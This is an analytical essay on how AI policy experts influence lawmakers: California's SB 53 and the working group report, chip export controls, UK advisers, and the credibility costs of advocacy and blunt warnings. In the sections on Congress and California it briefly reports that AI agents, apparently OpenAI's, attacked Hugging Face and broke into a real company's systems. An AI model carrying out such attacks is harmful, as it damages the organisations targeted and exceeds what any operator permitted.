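| Tests before release | Developers assess each model and keep the results | Companies disclose the tests and how independent any outside testers were | Large developers publish summaries and describe third parties' involvement |
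| Outside checks | Independent audits | Third-party assessment is "essential", and outside researchers need legal protection | No audits and no such protection |
| Incidents | Developers report to the attorney general | Developers must report, users may, and the definition starts narrow | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent, and the public may report |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Consider protecting reports of risks that break no law | Protected when they report catastrophic risks |
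| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Don't rely on computing power alone, and avoid generic tests of company size | Models above 10^26 operations, with full duties only for companies above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Keeping the scope current | A new state board changes it | Make both the thresholds and the measures easy to change | The state technology department recommends changes each year |
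| Public computing cluster | Planned | Not covered | Planned |

SB 53's incident rules follow the group's advice closely. They adopt two suggestions from Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that officials would not be overwhelmed. The details in the table come from Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' (2025) summary of the final text.

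The July version of the bill contains an even more telling match. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for clarity on how much time and access outside testers got before a model's release, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could reveal. The July bill required developers to publish the length and extent of the testers' access, whether the testers were independent, and any limits on what they could disclose. Few people would have arrived at that list separately. Most of the detail was gone by September. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, mentions only "descriptions of third-party involvement" in its summary of the final law.

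Much of the rest of SB 53 is weaker evidence of the group's influence, because SB 1047 contained earlier versions of it. The organisations that sponsored SB 53 told legislators that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53" and matched the bill's provisions to passages in the report. But two of the three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. They wanted published safety protocols and whistleblower protection before the working group existed, so their use of the report was at least partly strategic.

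### Where the experts' advice ran out

The bill differed from the report on outside checks. The July version of SB 53 did not require audits. Assembly committee staff called them a key element of the report that the bill did not yet address, and quoted the group's argument that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models. Wiener agreed to require yearly audits from 2030, which would give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill no longer required audits. San Francisco Public Press reports that the maximum fine also fell from $10 million in an earlier draft to $1 million.

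An official report from the governor's own experts therefore got audits into the bill but did not keep them there. The provisions that lasted were mostly ones that cost companies little. The bill's sponsors described its requirements as minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. This outcome fits Weiss's observation that research seldom prevails over strong political interests, although the public record does not show who got the audits removed.

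Legislators can use a report loosely, as they did when deciding which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues said that computing power should not be the only test. The Assembly committee cited this advice when it proposed a second test, yearly revenue of more than $100 million. But the researchers had also called generic tests of company size "generally undesirable", because a small company can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They allowed that a revenue test could make sense if the aim was to spare start-ups, and the committee also gave that aim. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently used the $100 million figure, which did not come from the report, in a proposal for transparency rules. Legislators raised it to $500 million before the bill passed.

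The final law also leaves out the group's advice that companies disclose more about how they acquire training data and how people use their models. A separate California law already required some disclosure about training data.

### Who confirms it, and would it have happened anyway?

The people involved agree that the report mattered. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called it a roadmap and said the law built on it. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes Wiener thanking the governor for convening the group and the three leaders saying the law "moves us towards" their principles.

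All of these witnesses had a stake in what they said. Newsom had vetoed one of Senator Wiener's AI safety bills and was signing another, and he could cite the report as his reason instead of saying he had changed his mind. Wiener needed Newsom's signature. The three leaders were the most careful, since they described moving towards a principle rather than adopting it.

Newsom's explanation also doesn't account for a similarity between the two bills. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. If that objection had decided the matter in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. He is at least as likely to have signed SB 53 because it required much less. It contained no ban on releasing dangerous models, no compulsory shutdown switch and no new regulator.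 The Senate's staff listed eight organisations opposed to it in September 2025, compared with 165 opponents of SB 1047. The two counts may not be comparable, but the difference is too large for counting methods alone to explain.

New York gives a rough idea of what might have happened without the working group. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill with safety protocols, incident reports and audits, the same month the California group finished its report. Bommasani and colleagues mention that legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering such bills. So the main ideas in SB 53 were available to any legislator. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that New York's version takes effect in January 2027.

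The working group therefore probably did not give Wiener the idea for an AI safety law, or most of its content. It more plausibly explains why the governor accepted one in 2025, and why that law focuses on disclosure and incident reports. Even this is uncertain, because the bill became milder as it gained the experts' backing, and either change might have been enough to persuade the governor.

By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on whether to update the law's definitions, including who counts as a large developer. If it proposes a test based on what models can do or how many people use them, that would be better evidence of the report's influence than Newsom's remarks at the signing, because the department would be taking up the group's advice after legislators had not followed it.

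### Researchers who entered the White House

Policies are harder to trace to experts who join a government, because outsiders rarely see the memos those experts write. On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. By then several people from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had worked in the White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, took a senior post on technology and national security there in 2021 and left a few months before the rules came out. Saif Khan, who had written much of CSET's research on the chip industry, joined the staff of the National Security Council.

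Khan had argued in his research that China depended on chipmaking equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and that the three should restrict its export together. The 2022 rules on equipment closely matched this proposal, although the United States acted first and persuaded its allies afterwards. Khan had also favoured keeping China dependent on imported chips and blocking sales to particular users, such as the armed forces, whereas the new rules on chips cut the whole country off from the most advanced ones.

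The US would very likely have imposed some export controls without the CSET researchers. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Dutch government to stop sales of the most sophisticated chipmaking machines to China. The researchers probably had more effect on how the controls worked than on the decision to impose them, because the government still needed people who knew which machines China could not replace.

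Having experts inside one administration did not commit the next to the same policy. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip well above the limits set in 2022.

### Advisers around the British prime minister

The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned that spring about a race to build superhuman AI. Matt Clifford, another investor, helped prepare the international AI summit that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held at Bletchley Park in November. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit, and Hogarth remained its chair.

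Hogarth and Clifford had access, and Hogarth later led the body he is supposed to have influenced. But a prime minister picks advisers partly because he already likes their views. If Sunak had decided to take extreme risks seriously before he appointed Hogarth, the appointment resulted from that decision as well as contributing to later ones. The Californian case has the same problem, because Newsom chose the leaders of his working group after deciding what was wrong with SB 1047.

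Sunak also heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whom he met in May 2023, and he wanted Britain to be known for leading on AI safety. The United States announced its own institute the same week as the summit, which suggests the idea had support well beyond Downing Street, though American officials may have been responding to the British plans.

The advisers' role is easier to see in how the institute developed. The government could have set up another committee to write reports, but the institute hired technical staff and began testing companies' models itself, as a technology investor might have wanted. The institute survived Sunak's defeat in 2024, which ended the advisers' access to him. The new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Bommasani and colleagues suggested that its tests could help California decide which safety evaluations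 to trust.

### Two questions in the Hiroshima process

CeSIA's claims are smaller and in some ways easier to check. Segerie says that, besides the question on whistleblowers, CeSIA got a second question added to the Hiroshima questionnaire for AI companies, about the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become unreasonable unless the company reduced them. The companies' answers are public, so anyone can confirm that both subjects appear.

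This confirms the text but not who was responsible for it. By then whistleblower protection was one of the most common proposals in AI policy. It was in SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, and employees of AI companies had called for it in an open letter in 2024. The question about thresholds closely follows a promise that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so anyone who had read that promise might have suggested it.

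The resemblance doesn't count against Segerie, whose method is to offer officials wording that another official document already uses. But advisers who work this way deliberately avoid distinctive wording, so their influence is almost impossible to trace from the text. Dated drafts or a statement from the secretariat that manages the questionnaire would be much better evidence.

The commenter on Segerie's post who works in French AI policy also objected to the credit Segerie seemed to claim. The commenter thought this kind of influence was very hard to measure and that some of the results were unlikely to have come from CeSIA. Segerie had opened his account with a list of important policies that owed something to quiet work, and readers could easily take it as a list of CeSIA's achievements. He agreed that this was misleading and added that CeSIA had not been in the room for the vast majority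 of those policies. He now claims only results that outsiders can check or soon will be able to, and concedes that public pressure may have made officials willing to listen.

The objector's larger worry was that private advice escapes the criticism a bad paper would attract. If an adviser gives an official poor advice in private, nobody may ever find out, including the adviser. A group that believes it has influence will then carry on in the same way whether or not its advice is good.

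Segerie's most recent claim is that CeSIA contributed to the section on the behaviour of AI systems in a UNESCO draft on AI red lines. Red lines are things that AI systems should never do or that people should never use them for. UNESCO had a working group on the subject by mid-2026. The draft is still open, so CeSIA could publish its proposals before the final text appears, which it did not do for the Hiroshima questions.

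### When the lobbyists were the trusted advisers

Like experts who worry about AI, opponents of strict safety rules build relationships with legislators. In 2024 Politico reported on a loosely coordinated campaign in Washington, led by IBM and Meta. Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the billionaire Charles Koch and some smaller AI companies also took part. Its members argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

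In 2024, the two House members leading the chamber's AI task force sounded unconvinced by the case for regulating frontier models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had said the year before that AI "freaked" him out, and had called for regulation. Now he said that fear was not enough reason to legislate, and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers.

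If a safety organisation had told this story about itself, a sceptical reader would object as CeSIA's critic did. The lobbyists had access, and the legislators repeated some of their arguments. But neither legislator said that the lobbyists had changed his mind, and it was the reporter who put the conversations and the doubts side by side. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and could have formed his own opinion. Hall and Deardorff would suspect that the companies went to him because he was already sympathetic, in which case they were helping an ally rather than changing his mind.

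Lieu is the more likely case of persuasion, because he seems to have changed his position. Even so, his stated reason for doubt was that nobody had described the danger precisely enough, so he may have been reacting to weak arguments from supporters of regulation as much as to strong ones from IBM. His position also left room for a well-prepared researcher to persuade him, since it is easier to supply missing evidence than to change a settled belief that the risk is imaginary.

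The lobbyists also had an easier task. Supporters of a law must win over committees, both chambers and the president, while opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages, and most bills fail even without lobbying against them. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office complained that the federal government had still not passed comprehensive AI legislation. IBM and its allies could count that as a success, but Congress might well have passed nothing even if they had not lobbied.

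### The cases nobody collects

These stories can suggest how experts influence policy, but they cannot show how often they succeed. Almost every serious AI policy has some connection to an expert, so anyone who starts from successful policies and looks for experts will find them.

Suppose politicians consider 100 AI policies. Well-connected experts support 80 of them, and one in ten becomes law whether or not an expert is involved. Ten policies will pass, and about eight of these will have expert support. The experts' connections made no difference in this example, even though supporting eight of the ten successful policies looks like strong evidence that they did. An observer could discover this only by looking at the 72 policies that experts supported but that failed.

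SB 1047 would be one of the 72. Two of the most respected scientists in the field supported it and it passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. The audits that the Assembly committee added to SB 53 would be another. Most failures are harder to find, because officials don't announce that they ignored a memo and advisers have no reason to.

Some failed attempts to advise officials go unrecorded, which makes experts look more influential than they are. Successes can also go unrecorded, since an adviser who wants to be trusted again will often let the minister take the credit. Nobody knows whether more failures or more successes are missing. California's case is well documented mainly because the governor commissioned his advice in public, so it is weak evidence of how often private advice to officials works.

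Organisations that do inside work could improve the evidence with little effort. Before a decision, they could write down which passages they are trying to change, how likely they think each change is without them, and whom they have spoken to, then give a sealed copy to someone independent. After a few years, that person could open the record and count the failures as well as the successes, so that nobody could pick out only the successes afterwards. The record still would not show what would have happened without the organisation.

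## Do advocacy and blunt warnings cost experts credibility?

Experts who favour a particular AI law can recommend it to officials, or they can describe the possible laws and leave the choice to them. Those who think AI might kill everyone must also decide whether to say so. Many experts expect to lose credibility by speaking plainly. Experiments with the public suggest that recommending a policy usually does little harm to a scientist's credibility, but that backing a candidate for office can damage it badly. The evidence on frightening warnings is weaker and comes mostly from recent cases in California and Washington.

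### Honest brokers and issue advocates

The political scientist Roger Pielke gave the best-known account of this choice in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He imagines a visitor who asks a local where to eat. An issue advocate recommends one restaurant, while an honest broker describes all the restaurants in town and lets her choose by her own tastes and budget. Pielke also describes two kinds of experts who stay further from politics. The pure scientist publishes findings without regard to their use, and the science arbiter answers factual questions from officials.

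Pielke accepts all these roles as legitimate but objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science. Suppose a researcher who wants licences for AI developers tells a committee that science requires them. Studies might show how often a model helps users make weapons, but whether this justifies licences also depends on how much the committee values innovation. Members can't weigh that properly if the researcher presents a value judgement as a scientific finding.

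Critics reply that nobody can be a neutral broker, because choosing which options to present is already a value judgement. Somebody has to choose, since a minister has no time to read about forty options. If a briefing paper's options run from doing nothing to making companies publish their safety tests, publication looks like the strict choice. If they also include a worldwide ban on superintelligence, even requiring licences looks moderate.

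The objection makes honest broking a matter of degree, but it can still be useful. A broker can say which options she left out and why, or work in a group whose members have different goals. California's working group took the latter approach, but an opponent of regulation would be unlikely to call its advice on disclosure neutral.

### When scientists take sides

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how much a scientist can advocate before losing the public's trust. A co-author describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* In summer 2014, the team asked over 1,200 American adults to read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The mildest version reported a finding, and others described risks, weighed possible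 responses or called for action in general terms. Two backed specific policies, one limiting carbon dioxide from power plants and the other building more nuclear plants.

According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six posts did not harm Wilson's credibility or his colleagues'. Only the call for nuclear plants lowered Wilson's own credibility. In *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, Jacobs concludes that scientists may want to avoid very specific proposals. But the proposed limit on power plants was also specific and did not lower Wilson's credibility, so readers may have objected to nuclear power rather than to how specific the proposal was. With only about 200 readers for each post, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a small loss of trust.

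A scientific journal that endorsed a presidential candidate lost much more credibility. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. A randomly chosen half read a summary of *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and the other half read about the journal's new design. The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

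| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

Among people who had not read about the endorsement, Trump supporters rated *Nature* 0.39 lower than Biden supporters did on how well informed it was. Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' rating by more than twice that gap. Only the first of the figures for Biden supporters is clearly different from zero.

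The loss of trust also changed what people did. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, the endorsement reduced the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s from 37 to 23 per cent. It had no detectable effect on participants' opinions of the two candidates.

Surprise seems to explain much of the damage. Trust fell two to three times as far among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one. An expert whose views are already well known may therefore lose little trust by repeating them, but a researcher with a reputation for neutrality risks more by taking a side.

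Both experiments tested members of the public, who answered soon after reading a short text. Officials who have worked with an expert for years have better evidence of the expert's honesty than one Facebook post. But they also pay close attention to who is on which side, so an endorsement might damage the expert's credibility more with them than with the public.

### Trust already follows party

Officials may decide how much to believe scientists before any particular scientist speaks. Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang (2025) studied the research that American congressional committees and ideological think tanks cited between 1995 and 2021. The Journalist's Resource's *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science* reports that Democratic committees were 1.8 times more likely to cite science than Republican ones, and left-leaning think tanks were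 five times more likely to than right-leaning ones. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the papers were cited by both sides.

This small overlap does not by itself prove bias, because the parties' committees often studied different subjects, and there are so many papers that even two Democratic committees might share few citations. But the overlap stayed low when both sides wrote about the same issue. A left-of-centre and a right-of-centre think tank each published a document on the minimum wage. Together the documents cited 62 papers, but both cited only one of them. The left-of-centre document focused on who gains and loses from a higher minimum wage, and the right-of-centre document focused on jobs.

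Furnas and his co-authors also gathered more direct evidence about credibility by surveying nearly 3,500 people in and around politics, including congressional staff, lobbyists and state officials. Among Democrats, 44 per cent completely trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 10 per cent of Republicans. Including those with partial trust, the figures were 96 and 64 per cent. The gap between the parties was wider in this group than among likely voters. Republican offices may therefore start out trusting an AI researcher less than Democratic offices do, whatever she says about AI.

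AI has not yet divided the parties as climate change has. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Democrats generally favour heavier regulation but that lawmakers disagree widely within each party. Both parties may still listen to AI experts, which gives those experts a strong reason not to look partisan.

### Should experts ask for less than they want?

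People who fear that AI could cause human extinction disagree about how much of that fear to share with officials. One side thinks that moderate requests preserve trust and can become law, and that an official who hears someone demand a stop to AI development may not listen to anything else the person says.

Leahy and Alfour (2023) attacked this reasoning in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Connor Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour is the ControlAI adviser who later criticised Segerie's way of measuring influence. They had met many people who privately thought that work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) should stop. In public, these people praised responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief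 in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every sentence is true.

Leahy and Alfour also thought experts' silence was bad strategy. Politicians and investors told them that most AI safety experts did not want to stop AI development, so the silence made the minority who called for a stop look extreme. Leahy and Alfour say experts who feel trapped by the Overton window (the range of policies that politicians can safely support) help keep it narrow by being cautious. They admit that anyone who speaks out will suffer personally at first.

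Some of their targets denied hiding their views. Leahy and Alfour had singled out the AI researcher Paul Christiano for his silence. He replied that he often said building AI more slowly would reduce the risk, but that he expected a coordinated slowdown to be costly and to need clearer evidence of danger. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, argued that many of the people under attack did not secretly agree with Leahy and Alfour, because they believed well-designed safety rules could bring the risk below 10 per cent.

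Asking for a second-best policy isn't dishonest either. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay gave the example of somebody who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it could pass. She deceives nobody unless she hides her preference for $20. Similarly, if an official asks an adviser on AI policy whether a reporting law would make AI safe, and she thinks it wouldn't, she can say so and still recommend the law. If she says yes, the official may believe he has solved the problem and never come back to it.

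Accusing people of lying can damage working relationships. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, thought it was nearly impossible to keep discussing anything with people after accusing them of bad faith. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour. After moving to Washington, she became more sympathetic to people who work with government, though she still thought that withholding beliefs makes it harder for everyone else to be honest.

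Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the case for bluntness less harshly in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that listeners notice embarrassment, so an expert who sounds ashamed of a belief teaches them to dismiss it. At one dinner with an elected official, the other guests suggested only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

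Soares's other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time of Soares's writing, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately were willing to do so publicly. This suggests that blunt warnings did not make these members think less of him, but also that politicians find it much easier to believe an expert than to say publicly that they do.

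The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a footnote to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says that by courage he means naming the main danger plainly, not being rude. An expert can tell a senator what she believes and offer to work with him wherever their interests overlap. A commenter who broadly agreed with Soares warned that if a speaker treats the danger as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener, the listener may feel the speaker takes him for an idiot.

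An expert can be blunt about the danger of AI and still make modest requests. ControlAI does both in its briefings, and about half of the parliamentarians it meets agree to support its statement.

### One vetoed bill, two explanations

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to settle the dispute from a single failure. Soares had advised its drafters to say that AI threatened human extinction and to demand regulation with strong enforcement. They chose a milder bill, and Newsom vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed.

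Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz talked about losing the lead to China, and J.D. Vance, now vice-president, about protecting large companies from competition. Neither treated AI regulation as a way to prevent extinction. Soares thinks this was partly because the bill asked for little more than annual safety reports. He argues that people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more, so the bill's supporters seemed to have some other motive.

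Soares's description of the bill leaves out its strongest provisions, such as compulsory audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Politicians who saw the bill as a burden on industry were therefore not simply reacting to its weakness. Soares concedes that the veto was consistent with both his view and his friend's, so it couldn't show which was right.

California's next steps are better evidence for moderation. A milder bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 after losing its audit requirement. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Newsom has since signed two more AI safety laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither requires a shutdown switch, but together they restore some of the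 outside checking that SB 53 left out.

These laws are evidence against the view that a modest first law uses up legislators' interest in the subject, but they don't prove that modest requests open the way to stronger ones. By then, AI agents had broken into a real company's computer systems, which made outside checks easier to defend. A stricter law passed in 2024 might also have been in force before the break-in.

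### Congress after the Hugging Face attack

In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese AI researchers together for a public panel at the Capitol. One of them, David Krueger, said three years of warnings had produced little response from governments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

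By September, members of both parties were discussing AI safety bills. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating one of them with the Republicans Cruz and John Thune. LaCasse cites sources who said this bill existed largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had left with a warning that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction.

If the anonymous sources are right, a very blunt warning led senators to negotiate over what Klobuchar called "commonsense guardrails". Unlike most campaigners, Coxon was leaving an AI company, so officials had less reason to suspect him of serving its interests. The attack on Hugging Face probably also made senators more willing to listen to him.

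The attack also seems to have changed Ted Lieu's position. In 2024 he had wanted to know what harm an AI law was meant to prevent, and the attack was a more convincing answer than a warning could have been. After it, he and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would require developers of powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down.

### Hinton's closed-door briefing

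Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress on 16 September 2026. A week earlier, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders would hold a bipartisan briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. According to HuffPost Greece's *Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), nobody took minutes or gave sworn testimony because the meeting was a briefing, not a hearing. The public information about it comes from participants who spoke to reporters afterwards.

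Hinton spoke to reporters with the bluntness that Soares favors. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI would get out of control unless people slowed it down. He thought Congress had "maybe a year" left in which to respond, and little longer than that, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

The legislators who spoke afterwards took him seriously. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren said only the last few minutes remained to gain meaningful control of AI agents. But SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report drawing on NBC News, says that Sanders had invited both parties and only one Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, came.

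The Republicans who stayed away weren't there to see Hinton's manner in the room, so it can't explain their absence. Some may have been busy, because the House was about to leave for the midterm elections, and others may have distrusted the host. Sanders is on the left of American politics, and *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that he and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Furnas and his co-authors' findings suggest that an invitation from Sanders would carry less weight with Republicans than one from Kennedy. If Hinton wants to reach Republicans, a Republican host might help more than softer language.

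Kennedy wasn't a typical convert either, since he had his own bill to require shutdown switches for AI agents. He asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* quotes Kennedy describing the switch as only an emergency shut-off. So a modest request from a senator of the majority party also failed. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by the day of Hinton's briefing, there was almost no chance of passing anything before the midterms. A law was therefore very unlikely in those weeks, however Hinton had put his case.

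### How much evidence should officials wait for?

Experts who avoid blunt warnings often say that policy should follow the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise a strict version of this idea in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that governments that demand very strong evidence before acting will systematically neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. Companies also know that calls for more research can delay regulation, a tactic the tobacco industry used for decades. So Casper and his co-authors want the first AI rules to produce evidence, for example by making companies disclose more about their systems.

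In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) defend evidence-based policy. They want governments to use the evidence they have, rather than simply wait, and to adopt policies that generate more evidence, such as testing before release and protection for outside researchers. The two papers therefore mostly agree on what to do first.

They are more likely to disagree about rules that would stop a company from releasing a model before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. Evidence alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on whether a needless delay is worse than a missed catastrophe. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. The rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 2 per cent, so nobody needs to show that the disaster is likely. An expert who says the evidence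 is too weak for such a rule is judging how much risk is acceptable, and so is one who says it is strong enough. An honest broker would tell officials how probable the disaster must be for each option to make sense.

### Frightening numbers and failed forecasts

Neither Kotcher's nor Zhang's experiment tested the effect of stating a frightening probability, which is different from advocating a policy. Hinton, for example, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and someone could accept that figure and still oppose every AI bill. Even so, a warning can immediately lower trust in the adviser who gives it, as in the example based on Morris's model.

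Experts who share these fears also give very different numbers. At the April panel, the physicist Max Tegmark put the risk from unregulated AI well above 20 per cent. In 2023, a ControlAI video played from a truck in Parliament Square quoted Christiano as giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 50 per cent chance of doom overall. Part of the spread comes from different questions, since Hinton was talking about extinction and Tegmark about the collapse of civilisation. But an official could easily conclude that the experts are guessing, so an expert who gives a number should say exactly what it is the probability of and what would change her mind.

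Supporters of candour disagree about whether small probabilities persuade anyone. A commenter on Soares's essay warned that people have learned to ignore appeals to tiny chances of enormous harm, and Soares agreed that such appeals do damage. Yet after Hinton's briefing, Kennedy said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI endangering humanity should make Congress take the problem seriously. An expert who puts the risk at 20 per cent would mislead him by saying 1 per cent, but she could point out that his argument holds at either figure.

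Events can publicly disprove a forecast with a date, but they rarely disprove a probability. Suppose one adviser says there is a 20 per cent chance of a major AI disaster each year, another says 2 per cent, and an official thinks they are equally likely to be right. After one year without a disaster, her confidence that the first adviser is right falls only from 50 to 45 per cent. After five years without one, it is about 27 per cent. If he had instead said that a disaster was 95 per cent certain within the year, her confidence in him would fall to about 5 per cent after one year without a disaster.

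Hinton's "maybe a year" could look like a failed forecast even if he is right. He was estimating how long Congress has to act, not when a catastrophe will happen. If there is no law and no disaster by September 2027, the deadline may have passed without anyone being able to tell, but legislators who remember only the number will probably think he was wrong.

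## Should ideas be published openly or shaped for policymakers?

A researcher with an idea for an AI rule can publish it, so that anyone can use or criticise it, or send it privately to the official writing the rule. She also has to decide how far to shape it, which means selecting, simplifying, framing or timing it for a particular decision-maker.

Whether to publish an idea and whether to shape it for policymakers are separate choices. A campaign leaflet is public and heavily shaped, while an unpublished 60-page paper that a researcher e-mails to a minister's adviser is private and not shaped at all. Keeping advice private shields it from outside criticism, and shaping it can mislead readers even when it is published.

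### Translating, selecting, framing and withholding

In a hypothetical study, researchers want to know how long outside testers need with an AI model before its release. They plant 20 faults in a model and recruit 20 teams to look for them. The ten teams given one week find 30 per cent of the faults on average, and the ten given four weeks find 55 per cent. One of the researchers wants to use the results to advise a regulator who is drafting a rule on how much access companies must give testers.

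He will have to translate the result into more familiar words without changing the claim, because "a difference of 25 percentage points" means less to most people than "nearly twice as many faults". He will also have to select what to include, since the regulator has no use for most of a 40-page paper. He can also frame the result by linking it to something she already cares about. If she worries about foreign spies, he might say that longer tests would reveal more of the weaknesses that spies could exploit. This is fair if the planted faults included such weaknesses, but misleading otherwise.

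He can also withhold something that would weaken his case, such as another study in which extra time made no difference. Selecting and withholding both leave things out, but withholding leaves out a fact the regulator would want to know before she decided. She probably wouldn't care which software the testers used, but she would certainly want to hear about the other study.

An adviser is sometimes right to withhold information. He shouldn't circulate instructions for exploiting a fault that the company hasn't fixed, and he can tell the regulator that he has left them out. Withholding information to protect his influence, like the social scientist in Morris's model, is harder to defend. Leahy and Alfour would call that lying if it predictably misled the regulator.

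Framing is harder to judge. Segerie thinks an adviser's understanding of the risks should shape the memos he writes for officials. This does little harm if the officials know his views, but if they take a memo for a neutral summary, it comes close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy.

### One finding at three lengths

The table shows which of the invented study's seven qualifications might remain in a competent two-page memo, and which might remain in a sentence that the regulator could repeat to her minister: "Testers who had a month found nearly twice as many faults as those who had a week, but they still missed almost half."

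| Qualification | Paper | Two-page memo | Spoken sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The gap is 25 points, with a plausible range of 11 to 39 | "The gap could be much smaller or larger" | Lost |
| Faults missed after four weeks | 45 per cent | 45 per cent | "Almost half" |
| Kind of fault | The researchers planted them all | Kept | Lost |
| Kind of model | One model, much smaller than the leading ones | Kept | Lost |
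| Other lengths of access | Nobody tested two or three weeks | Kept | Lost |
| Testers | Graduate students, with no professionals | Lost | Lost |
| Scoring | A stricter definition of "found" cuts the gap to 18 points | Lost | Lost |

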